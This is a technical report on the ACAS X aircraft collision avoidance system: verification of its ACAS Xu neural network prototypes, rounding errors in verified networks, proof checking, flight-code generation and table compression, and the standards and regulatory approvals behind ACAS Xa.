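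In the most worrying case, the tail chase, the intruder comes up from behind and is going to cross behind the ownship and overtake it on the right. With the published starting positions and speeds, the two aircraft would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both flew straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 feet away, the network advises a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right for most of a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart. The system has caused an NMAC. Bak and Tran point out that a system can cause NMACs in particular encounters and still have a good risk ratio.

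In the first encounter, the network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. By their figures, a strong left turn through 90 degrees instead, begun at the same moment, would have kept the ownship more than 4,000 feet from the intruder's path.

The encounter with the fast ownship is a much narrower failure. When the aircraft lose vertical separation, they are 498.5 feet apart horizontally, 1.5 feet inside the 500-foot limit. The software switches through ten of the 45 networks as the time to loss of vertical separation runs down, so checking any single network could not have found this path.

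In the encounter with the slower intruder, the advisory jumps from weak left to strong right after 142 seconds, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and its bearing changes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the network's structure does not force its outputs to be similar at both ends. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the NMAC, though they did not confirm it by changing the input and repeating the encounter.

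No policy can protect a slow aircraft from every fast intruder, because a fast intruder can turn to chase it. A proof for all possible intruders is therefore impossible. But chasing does not explain these four failures, because the intruder never turns in any of them.

The failures come from an early prototype, so they are not direct evidence about the tables in the approved standard. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the original table, so the networks may have copied some of the faults from it. Bak and Tran also took each advisory straight from the network's scores, without the run-time costs, which might have changed some of the turns. The counterexamples still show that these 45 networks, used on their own, do not always prevent NMACs, even in easy conditions.

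### Where the rounded system is safe

Because many failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried again with the ownship's speed limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With positions rounded to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second, the program proved all 3.7 million partitions safe in about 32 minutes. When they lowered the speed range to 950 to 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and further refinement led to the counterexample at 964.1 feet per second.

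The proof covers little of what a drone does, because 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof also applies to the rounded system, not to the original networks. It checks for an NMAC only once a second, but aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot width of the NMAC zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets of states would extend the method to continuous time.

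The second limitation would disappear if the software on the aircraft also rounded its inputs. The networks would then behave like a very large lookup table, and a proof about the rounded system would apply to the policy in use. Rounding would probably reduce performance slightly.

Rounding also makes the analysis much faster. With the ownship at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the speeds used for HorizontalCAS, the program proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on 128 processors. That is at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for HorizontalCAS. However, the HorizontalCAS proof covers networks that receive unrounded inputs.

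### How many failures random simulation finds

Bak and Tran also searched for NMACs by random simulation, under the same ideal assumptions. For each vertical situation, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number the developers used in their first comparison of the table and the network. They drew the starting angles and speeds uniformly from the whole operating range.

Each batch of 1.5 million contained an average of about 17 NMACs when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. At the lower rate, roughly 93 percent of batches would contain none. NMACs are rarer when vertical separation is changing because the aircraft have to be close horizontally at the moment they lose vertical separation.

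The simulations also missed whole kinds of failure that the backward search found. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, every NMAC in 150 million runs involved an intruder flying at more than 927 feet per second, but the search found an NMAC with an intruder flying at 390. When vertical separation was changing, the fastest ownship in a simulated NMAC flew at 343 feet per second, while the fastest in the search flew at 964.

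These rates do not predict how often the networks would fail in service, because real traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and angles. Many of the failing combinations, such as a drone at 68 knots and an intruder at 650, must be uncommon. The comparison does support the conclusion that a simulation study of this size can easily miss every failure.

### Applying the safe regions to networks

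Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, prove closed-loop safety without following encounters through time. They reuse the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had derived for vertical advisories, which an intruder cannot leave while the pilot complies. A network is therefore safe if it only ever switches to an advisory whose safe region also contains the intruder:

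s is in the safe region of the current advisory → s is in the safe region of the advisory that N(s) selects

This statement concerns one run of the network, as do the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested. Unlike those properties, it becomes a guarantee for the whole encounter, with no time limit, when combined with the earlier proof about aircraft motion.

The proof is difficult mainly because the safe regions have curved boundaries, and tools such as nnenum accept only straight ones. The boundaries are curved because the height an aircraft gains while accelerating depends on the square of the time. The researchers' program, N³V, encloses each curve between straight lines and uses nnenum to search for violations. It then checks each suspected violation against the exact curve. In the small region around a suspected violation, the network is a linear formula, so this check involves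 only the network's few inputs.

Teuber and colleagues applied N³V to a set of vertical-advisory networks with six hidden layers of 45 units. The intruder flies level, and between 6 and 40 seconds remain before the loss of horizontal separation. The last two columns give the number of separate regions in which the program found violations and the time it took.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with violations | Hours |
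|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 feet per minute | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

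In one of the violations, the network reverses a climb advisory to a descent, which leads to an NMAC six seconds later. The exact check was needed for one of the two safe results, because the straight-line approximation alone produced false violations after "do not climb".

Even the two safe results are limited. The analysis, like that of Jeannin and colleagues, leaves out "clear of conflict", so it does not rule out an NMAC that happens because the network issues no alert. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they also found violations after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

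The unsafe results are compatible with the VerticalCAS proof because the two studies used different networks and checked different sets of states. Julian and Kochenderfer started 40 seconds out and followed only the states that their networks could lead to. Teuber and colleagues tested every state in the safe region, including some that may never arise in flight. A later advisory might also correct some of the violations, as with the counterexamples in the ACAS Xa table.

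A complete list of violations can help engineers repair a network. Teuber and colleagues tried this on a simpler network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. About 3 percent of its inputs led to unsafe actions, so they trained it further with more starting points from those unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V proved the network safe except at very short distances, where a separate emergency brake could take over. They did not report a similar repair of the collision avoidance networks.

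Most research on the ACAS Xu networks has focused on open-loop properties, as Bak and Tran noted in 2022. The main ACAS Xu benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe still consists of the original ten properties.

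## Whether the proofs cover the software that runs

The proofs about the ACAS Xu networks treat each network as a formula in exact arithmetic. An aircraft would instead carry a compiled program that evaluates the formula with rounded numbers, on a particular processor, once a second. A correct theorem about the formula can fail to hold for the program if any of these steps goes wrong:

| Step | What can go wrong |
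|---|---|
| A verifier analyses the formula | A bug or rounding error makes it miss a counterexample |
| Engineers translate the trained network into code | The code computes a slightly different formula |
| A processor runs the code | Rounding changes which advisory has the lowest score |
| The program has to finish on time | A slow run delays the advisory |
| Other software uses the scores | It picks the wrong network, or adds costs that the proof left out |

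### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the result of every operation. The order of the operations can therefore affect the answer.

Suppose the system advises the action with the lowest score, and a weak left turn scores 0.5. The score for "clear of conflict" is 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 − 1,000, which is exactly 0.8, so the system should advise the turn. A computer that keeps only four significant digits and adds from left to right would round 1,000.4 to 1,000 at each addition and get 0, so it would advise "clear of conflict" instead.

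| Order of additions | Rounded steps | Score for "clear of conflict" | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1,000, then 1,000, then 0 | 0 | Clear of conflict |
| Small numbers first | 0.8, then 1,001, then 1 | 1 | Weak left |

Both programs implement the same formula. Networks usually use single-precision numbers, which keep about seven digits, so the rounding errors are much smaller than in this example. These errors can still change the advisory when two scores are nearly equal.

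*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point errors can defeat a verifier. Jia and Rinard used image classifiers and a verifier called MIPVerify, which is sound and complete in theory. For 32 images from each of two standard datasets, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the classification. They then took the changed image that came closest to being misclassified and added random changes of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range.

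Jia and Rinard ran the networks with five different software routines, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. One fast routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

Tools that overestimate a network's range of outputs are harder to defeat in this way, because their proofs usually leave some slack. Jia and Rinard tried CROWN, the predecessor of alpha-beta-CROWN, on one collection of adjusted images, and it could not prove any of them safe. To get a false proof from CROWN, they had to build a network for the purpose.

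Jia and Rinard searched for the worst cases. Ordinary encounters would rarely fall so close to a boundary between advisories, and near a boundary the network scores the two advisories as about equally good. Rounding is therefore probably less dangerous than the closed-loop failures that Bak and Tran found, but a proof that ignores it does not strictly cover the program.

A safety margin can make a proof hold for the software that runs, if engineers know how large the rounding errors can be. Suppose they show that rounding changes each score by at most 0.01. If they also prove that some turn always scores better than "clear of conflict" by more than 0.02, rounding cannot reverse the order of the two scores. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin guarantees nothing. The error bound has to hold for the particular routine on the aircraft, and the proof has to account for rounding in the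 verifier too.

They also suggest restricting the weights and the values inside the network to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can remove small errors by rounding to the nearest allowed value. Bak and Tran's method of rounding the inputs leaves a finite list of them, so engineers could in principle run the flight code itself on each one.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, and a user can't check an answer of "no counterexample exists" on its own. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Marabou that writes a proof of this answer for a simpler program to check.

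They illustrate this with a network that has two hidden units in a row:

z₁ = x₁ − x₂,  h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = −2h₁,  h₂ = max(0, z₂),  y = h₂

The proof shows that y cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. It is a tree that splits the problem by whether each unit is on or off, and each branch ends in a contradiction.

| Case | Contradiction |
|---|---|
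| First unit off | z₁ must be at most 0, but x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 |
| First unit on, second off | y must be 0, but also at least 0.25 |
| Both units on | z₂ must be at least 0, but −2x₁ + 2x₂ is at most −2 |

To reach the last contradiction, the verifier has to combine several equations. The proof records how many times to add each one. In this case, the checker takes −2 times the equation x₁ − x₂ − z₁ = 0, adds −z₂ − 2h₁ = 0 once, and adds −2 times z₁ − h₁ = 0. The result is

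−2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0

The left side is at most −2, when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 0. It can't equal 0, so this case has no solution.

Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that such a list of multipliers exists whenever a linear problem has no solution. In general, the equations have the form A·V = 0, where V lists the variables and A their coefficients. The proof of a case is a list of multipliers w for which

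wᵀ·A·V < 0, for every V within its bounds

The checker only has to multiply, add and look at the bounds, and confirm that the tree covers every case. If the verifier tightened a bound, the proof must include a separate list of multipliers to justify that step.

Producing the proofs added 5.7 percent to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than the original verification. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the current tool, Marabou produced proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. The proofs contained more than 1.46 million cases. The built-in checker accepted over 99.99 percent of these cases, and a trusted general-purpose solver confirmed the rest, fewer than 150.

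Some of the other 67 problems have counterexamples and need no such proof. The 180 problems appear to be the first four properties applied to all 45 networks. If so, the 2026 competition results imply that the property holds in at least 133 of them, and at least 20 of those would lack a checkable proof. One obstacle is size, because the number of splits, and with it the length of a proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

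The checker can also be wrong. The first was a C++ program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The replacement avoids floating-point instability. Its developers formally verified the core of the checking procedure but left open how to verify the whole implementation.

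A checked proof largely removes the need to trust the verifier. But the proof assumes that the formula is evaluated in exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors in the aircraft's computer.

### From a trained network to flight code

A trained network is usually stored as a file for a machine-learning library, but certified avionics need source code that engineers can trace and time. De Albuquerque (2023) presented ACETONE, a program that generates C code from such a file, with ACAS Xu as one of its test cases. Its developers designed the code to preserve the network's behavior and to be simple enough for a tool to calculate the longest time it can take to run. The longest time matters, rather than the average, because ACAS X has to produce an advisory every second.

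Using several processor cores makes the code faster but harder to analyse. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) treats the calculation as a scheduling problem and fixes in advance which core does which part. It checks the timing by analysis and experiment.

The model file can also cause errors if two programs interpret it differently. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) extends a standard file format to record how engineers have divided the calculation between processors, which makes each change traceable. But even with an exact record of the order of additions, the results can differ from those of exact arithmetic, so someone still has to show that the proved properties hold despite these differences.

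### A safety net made of table data

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour and colleagues (2021) treated the ACAS Xu table as the specification and tried to prove that the networks agree with it. Wherever the proof fails, the aircraft uses stored pieces of the table instead of the networks. They call these pieces a safety net.

The method divides the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. The network passes in a box if every advisory it can give there is one the table gives at a corner of that box. If the table gives weak left and strong left at the corners, for example, the network may give either but may not advise a right turn. In 87 percent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at all corners, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box.

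DeepPoly, a fast tool that overestimates the range of a network's outputs, checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and a similar tool called Planet then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. In flight, a small program checks whether the aircraft is in a failed box. If it is, the program uses the stored table data; otherwise, it runs the network.

These proofs cover the space between grid points, but those made with Reluplex do not allow for rounding errors. According to Jia and Rinard, DeepPoly's method does allow for them, provided that the flight code calculates its sums in the plain way.

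The demonstration covered only the part of the table where the two aircraft are at the same altitude and flying at 438 and 414 feet per second. That part has 304,000 boxes, compared with about 36.8 million for all combinations of speed. Damour and colleagues argued that these speeds are usually the worst case, but a complete system would need proofs for the other speeds too.

The published memory figures conflict. Damour and colleagues report that the failed boxes take up 974 kilobytes for the networks Katz and colleagues analysed, and about 4 kilobytes for each of their own two designs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study but gives 162 and 39 kilobytes for the boxes, and 122 and 218 megabytes for the networks. The network figures look too high, because one of the two designs has the same layers as the original networks, and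 45 networks of that size need only 2.4 megabytes. All of these figures are far below the 4 gigabytes of the full tables.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran each network at every grid point, rather than analysing boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. In the best designs, the networks were right at 97 percent or more of the points. Each network and its stored corrections together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS.

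This check runs the network, so it accounts for rounding errors in the network's arithmetic, as long as the aircraft uses the same code on an equivalent processor. But it covers only the grid points, so the guarantee applies only if the aircraft rounds its inputs to the grid.

A safety net also reproduces the table's faults. Damour and colleagues partly addressed this concern by planning simulations that compare the hybrid system with the real table over whole encounters. These tests are part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) develops a similar argument for ACAS Xu under the draft industry standard for machine learning.

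### Exact compression without a network

Neural networks may not be needed to save memory. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, shrank five ACAS Xu tables of 944 megabytes each to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes without changing any advisories.

A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no tests in which identical branches are stored only once. Suppose a system should turn if the intruder is close and either ahead or fast. The first test is whether the intruder is close. If it isn't, the system doesn't turn, so this test alone settles four of the eight combinations. The ACAS Xu diagrams test the binary digits of the grid position, and they are small because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory.

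Boniol and colleagues converted the diagrams into about 1.5 million lines of C code and checked the code's output against every entry in the tables. This test covers the translation and the compiler as well as the compression. On a desktop computer, the code took 0.45 microseconds per state on average, compared with 1.6 for a network and 123 for the original table.

They also compared five of the prototype networks with the tables. The networks gave the table's advisory in 92 to 99 percent of states where the table advises no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it advises a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent for turns. The choice of tables may explain some of the difference, since the five tables used here have about 449 million states in total and the one used for training had 120 million.

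The diagrams also made it easy to test the ten properties from 2017 on the tables. Properties 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 held in all five tables. Property 8 held in the one table to which it applies, which supports the view that its failure in the network was a compression error. Properties 5 and 7 each failed in two tables. Katz and colleagues had tested them on only one network each, so these failures do not necessarily contradict their results, but they show that a property proved for one network may be false elsewhere in the system. The paper also reports failures of properties 1 and 2, but these are harder to interpret because the properties concern scores and the diagrams store only the chosen advisory.

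The method's main weakness is that its diagrams leave out the scores. ACAS Xu needs them to combine several intruders, so the diagrams work for only one, and Boniol and colleagues expect that adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger. Similarly, the safety nets guarantee the advisory for one intruder in a known state, but not the scores that the software averages when the position is uncertain.

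### The same chain for a plain table

A program can establish what a plain table contains by reading every entry, as Jeannin and colleagues' program did, so the table needs no verifier. The aircraft can carry an identical copy, and its equipment can detect accidental changes to the data with a checksum, a number calculated from the whole file. A network's weights can have a checksum too, but an undetected error in the weights could affect the scores for every input.

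The lookup code still needs testing. ACAS Xa takes a weighted average of the costs at neighbouring grid points. Tests at the grid points may miss a mistake in the weights, because one entry receives all the weight there. Test vectors, which are sample inputs paired with the correct outputs, therefore have to include states between grid points, at the edges of the table and close to the boundaries between advisories. Test vectors are especially important because manufacturers write their own code from the published algorithms.

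Rounding also affects these averages, so two correct programs may choose different advisories when climbing and levelling off have almost the same average cost. But engineers can bound the error by hand, because averaging neighbouring entries takes only a few operations, far fewer than evaluating an ACAS Xu network with more than 13,000 weights and constants.

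## What regulators approved and on what evidence

In their 2010 report to the FAA, Kochenderfer and colleagues singled out certification as a concern. Engineers could read the rules of TCAS II, but they might not be able to understand a table of computed costs by reading it, so the safety community would also need confidence in the method that generated the table. The designers expected the core of the certification process, large simulation studies and flight tests, to stay the same.

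### A design aid or the logic itself

The report described two ways to use an optimized policy. In one, engineers would use it as a design aid and keep writing the rules by hand. They would simulate their rules alongside the optimal policy, find the encounters where the rules did much worse, and revise the rules. The policy could also help justify settings such as the safety distance D in modified tau. The result would be pseudocode, which regulators already knew how to certify. But hand-written rules would not perform as well as the policy they imitated, and development would take longer.

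Alternatively, the aircraft could carry the table itself. Regulators would then certify the table and a small amount of pseudocode for looking up and combining the costs. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued that a new table could replace the old one as air traffic changed, without any change to the manufacturers' code, and that manufacturers would have less logic to write and check. Because the table is unreadable, the designers offered the record of how they had produced it, along with plots of the policy.

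They also mentioned more compact forms, including a decision tree, which an engineer might be able to read, and a formula fitted to the costs. The ACAS Xu networks, which came later, are formulas of this kind.

The readability of TCAS II's rules was a limited advantage. According to the same report, the logic contained rules of thumb "whose justification has been lost", and a recent correction to one part had caused unexpected effects in others. An engineer could follow every branch of the pseudocode without knowing why it was there. With a table, the model and the costs explain the policy as a whole, but there is no short explanation of why a particular entry favours a descent.

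The developers of ACAS X chose to put the table in the aircraft.

### From standard to approval

Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, write the standards for this kind of equipment, and regulators then refer to those standards in their own rules. For ACAS Xa the main steps were:

| Date | Document | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | RTCA DO-385 and EUROCAE ED-256 | Standard for ACAS Xa and Xo |
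| September 2019 | Change 1 to the standard | Corrections to requirements and tests |
| February 2020 | FAA Technical Standard Order C219 | Manufacturers can apply for approval of ACAS Xa equipment |
| November 2022 | ICAO Amendment 91 | International recognition as an alternative to TCAS II version 7.1 |
| June 2023 | RTCA DO-385A and EUROCAE ED-256A | Revised standard |
| March 2025 | Regulation (EU) 2025/343 | ACAS Xa permitted in European airspace |

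EUROCAE's Working Group 75 and RTCA's Special Committee 147 jointly wrote the ACAS X standard, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Eurocae, RTCA agencies update minimum standards for airborne collision avoidance*. The revised version, EUROCAE's *ED-256A* (2023), has one volume that sets the performance requirements, another that describes the algorithms, and supplementary material. It is 1,215 pages long because replacing hand-written rules with a table simplified only one part of the system.

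Manufacturers load the standard tables as data rather than computing their own, and they write the software that reads them. The standard also specifies test conditions and methods because, as EUROCAE and RTCA note, a measured result can depend on the measurement method.

The other variants have separate standards. RTCA and EUROCAE published the ACAS Xu standard in 2020 as DO-386 and ED-275, and RTCA published the ACAS sXu standard in 2022 as DO-396. ACAS Xr, the helicopter version, was still under development in January 2026, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026).

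### Who answers for the policy

A technical standard order sets the minimum performance for a type of equipment. To get approval, a manufacturer must show that its product meets the order. For ACAS Xa, the manufacturer has to show that the product behaves as the standard requires, but does not have to show that the standard's policy is a good one.

The software has to meet DO-178C, the aviation industry's standard for developing software. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test the code against the requirements. The standard is stricter where a failure would be more dangerous, with levels from A, the strictest, to E. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, gave these classifications for ACAS Xa:

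| Failure | Severity |
|---|---|
| An incorrect resolution advisory | Hazardous |
| A missing or late resolution advisory | Hazardous |
| A false resolution advisory | Major |

Software that could cause an incorrect advisory, or a missing one without warning to the crew, must meet Level B. The FAA allows such failures to be somewhat more frequent than is normal at this level, because pilots can also look out for other aircraft and controllers keep aircraft apart. But manufacturers may not use those protections to classify the failure as minor. Maggard reported that some applicants had done so for TCAS II, and that the problem persisted.

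The FAA became stricter partly because of a collision over Brazil in 2006 between a Boeing 737 and an Embraer jet. The Embraer's transponder and TCAS were off without its pilots realising, so neither crew received an advisory. The order for TCAS II had listed only loss of function as a failure and had not covered the effect of a missing resolution advisory.

Testing under DO-178C cannot reveal a bad policy that the software follows correctly. Suppose the table should give a cost of 0.1 for levelling off and 0.8 for staying silent, but an error in the designers' model swapped the two numbers. Software that reads the table correctly will choose the lower cost and stay silent, and it will pass its tests because the ACAS X standard it is tested against contains the same swapped numbers.

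Level B also requires tests that run every statement in the code and take every decision both ways. These tests cover hand-written rules better than they cover a table. TCAS II handles each special case with a branch in the code, so the tests have to reach it, whereas ACAS Xa stores most of those choices as data. A few lookups could run every line of the lookup code while reading only a tiny fraction of the table's entries. Evidence about the remaining entries has to come from simulation or from checks like those of Jeannin and colleagues.

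Lincoln Laboratory, the FAA, and the committees of RTCA and EUROCAE are therefore responsible for the policy, which they produced and adopted. The arrangement is older than ACAS X, since TCAS II manufacturers also implemented the same pseudocode as one another. Under this arrangement, every product built to the standard will have any fault that is in the policy, and the manufacturers cannot correct it on their own.

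The FAA also has two roles, since its TCAS program office sponsored the research and its certification staff set the conditions for approving the equipment. EUROCONTROL's simulations provided a check from outside the agency, but they used an encounter model adapted from the American one.

### Corrections after publication

The first changes to the standard came within a year. In September 2019, EUROCAE's *ED-256 Ch. 1 MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo functionality* (2019) announced changes to requirements and tests to correct problems found in the first implementations. The announcement does not name the problems, so they could have been anything from unclear wording to a serious fault. People raised further problems during the first public consultation on Change 1. EASA and the FAA asked for corrections for these to go into the same document, and EUROCAE held a second consultation focused on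 them.

An independent implementation can expose ambiguities in the written description that simulation misses. The developers can run millions of encounters with their own program without noticing an ambiguity, because they already know what they meant. A manufacturer has to interpret the document, and may produce a program that behaves differently.

The 2023 revision combined Change 1 with proposals from early implementations and from work on the other ACAS X variants. It came nearly five years after the first edition, and in September 2023 the FAA was still reviewing an updated order, C219a. A new table has to go through simulation, committees and regulators, although Kochenderfer and colleagues had expected tables to be easy to replace as the airspace changed, and replacing the data may be easy for a programmer. The revision also covered much more than the table, so the nearly five-year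 gap does not show how long a new table alone would take.

### Why Europe took five years longer

US operating rules require large airliners to carry a specified version of TCAS II, a later version, or an equivalent system, so the FAA could accept ACAS Xa without changing the rules. European law required the logic of TCAS II version 7.1, so an aircraft carrying ACAS Xa instead could not legally fly in European airspace.

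EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) recommended changing the law. EASA had received 315 comments on its collision avoidance proposals, but none on the proposed changes to the law. It expected mostly operational benefits, with fewer advisories and less disruption to traffic, and described the safety gain as limited. One comment asked EASA to require ACAS Xa on new aircraft, but EASA refused because the combined benefits were not well enough proven to justify a mandate.

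The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* took effect on 10 March 2025. Turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms at take-off, or are authorised to carry more than 19 passengers, must now have either TCAS II version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. The same choice applies to smaller aircraft whose owners install such a system voluntarily. The requirement does not cover drones.

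The Commission's stated reasons were that ICAO had already recognised ACAS Xa and that European rules have to reflect the state of the art. The regulation contains no technical assessment of the policy. It does not cover ACAS Xo, although Xa and Xo share a standard. One comment had suggested that Xo could prevent unnecessary advisories during parallel approaches at Madrid, but EASA had not yet assessed its use in Europe.

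The NTSB has gone further than EASA. It recommends that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and that existing aircraft be refitted with it. A bill in Congress would also promote its adoption.

### An approved standard without a certified product

Airlines have been slower to adopt ACAS Xa than its planners expected. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic management research, had predicted that voluntary installation would begin between 2020 and 2023. In September 2023, Maggard reported that the FAA had granted no approvals under its 2020 order and had received no applications. After the NTSB's January 2026 report on the Washington collision, The Air Current reported that the FAA still had not certified any commercial version. In June 2026, AIN (2026) described TCAS II version 7.1 as the latest standard for installed systems.

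Hardware does not seem to be the main obstacle. According to Aerospace America, the developers intended ACAS Xa to run on the same kinds of computer, antenna and display as TCAS II, so that an equipment maker could offer it as a software upgrade.

Airlines have had little reason to pay for the upgrade. TCAS II still satisfies both the American and the European rules. Until March 2025, an airliner with ACAS Xa instead of TCAS II could not have flown to Europe, which would have made the upgrade useless for many international fleets. These reasons are inferred from the rules, and the manufacturers have not given them as an explanation. The FAA added some pressure in March 2022, when it stopped accepting new applications under its TCAS II order.

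The drone versions are also at an early stage. In February 2026, the FAA updated its orders for equipment that helps drones detect and avoid other aircraft. Robert Rose, chief executive of the drone technology company Reliable Robotics, said in a post quoted by Unmanned Airspace that the new orders include a class of radar meant to support ACAS Xu. His company has tested a system based on ACAS X around airports and given the data to two RTCA committees for use in future standards, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*.

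Calling ACAS X approved means that a standard exists and that equipment meeting it may be used. An actual product, with its own code and processor, needs separate approval, which no manufacturer is known to have obtained.

### The evidence behind the approvals

The approvals relied mainly on evidence about how the finished system behaves. Maggard listed three improvements over TCAS II: a lower risk ratio, fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer resolution advisories. The developers measured all three in simulation or by replaying recorded traffic. In its opinion, EASA states that ACAS Xa had been validated for European airspace but gives no details. EUROCONTROL had published its simulation study two years earlier and supplied experts for EASA's work on the rules.

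| Evidence | Part in the approval of ACAS Xa |
|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | Main published basis for the claims about safety and alerts |
| Flight tests | Part of the process that the designers set out in 2010 |
| Proofs and exhaustive checks on the tables | Helped developers find faults in early versions; no known formal role |
| Proofs about neural networks | None known |
| Software assurance under DO-178C | Required for each product |

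Jeannin and colleagues passed their counterexamples to the developers, so their proofs may have improved the policy that regulators later accepted. But EASA's opinion, the Commission's regulation and Maggard's presentation do not mention any formal proof.

They do not mention neural networks either. A proof about the prototype networks could not have supported the approval of ACAS Xa, because ACAS Xa contains no such network.

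The 2010 report stressed the importance of confidence in the method that generates the table. The published approval documents contain little about this. Maggard's requirements apply to the equipment and its software, not to the program that computed the tables. The committees and the FAA knew the method well, since the FAA had funded it from the start, and this may have given them the confidence the designers wanted. But the published case is based on how the tables performed.

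### Whether ACAS X is certified machine learning

Some press accounts are very different. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, a 2026 article for the aviation site Leeham News, Bianco argued that the debate about artificial intelligence in air traffic control had come too late. He wrote that the FAA had already approved an AI-based system that overrides controllers and had been "operational on commercial aircraft for years". He also wrote that its designers had derived the logic by machine learning and that deep neural networks compress the tables on board.

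Bianco's claim about years of airline service conflicts with both Maggard's presentation and The Air Current's report. He is right that the FAA issued an order for ACAS Xa and that ICAO and Europe later accepted it, but he treats permission to use the system as if airlines had installed it.

Bianco's claim about neural networks confuses the approved tables with the research prototypes. FlightGlobal's report on the European regulation described the logic of ACAS Xa as a probabilistic model with a numeric lookup table. Bianco also cites the academic work on verifying the ACAS Xu networks as a sign of how thoroughly the system was checked before deployment, but that work, though thorough, concerned the prototypes.

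Pilots follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The same rule applies to TCAS II, whose logic people wrote by hand, so it does not show that regulators have given new authority to artificial intelligence.

Whether the tables count as machine learning depends on the definition. Bianco applies the term to the systems, as does *ACAS X Provides Next-Generation Collision Avoidance* (2023), a bulletin in MIT's online archive. Dynamic programming is closely related to reinforcement learning, and the developers adjusted the costs repeatedly after seeing how each table performed.

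A machine learning system, in the more usual sense, gets its behaviour by fitting examples or by trial and error. The ACAS X program instead calculated the best action from the probabilities and costs it was given. Kochenderfer and colleagues treated reinforcement learning as a separate method.

The trade press has not always counted ACAS X as machine learning. The system in the title of Warwick's Aviation Week article, *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, is a camera-based one that helps light-aircraft pilots spot traffic. For certification, ACAS Xa is ordinary software with a very large data file, and the FAA asks for the same software standard as for other avionics.

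### The unfinished standard for machine learning

An aircraft system that contains a trained network needs further evidence. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, but no one writes a requirement for an individual weight in a network. Engineers also have to show that the training data were suitable and that the network behaves acceptably on inputs that were not in those data.

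EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are writing a joint standard (EUROCAE's ED-324, SAE's ARP6983) on how to develop and certify artificial intelligence in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE describes it as the first international standard on the subject. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists the standard as still under development.

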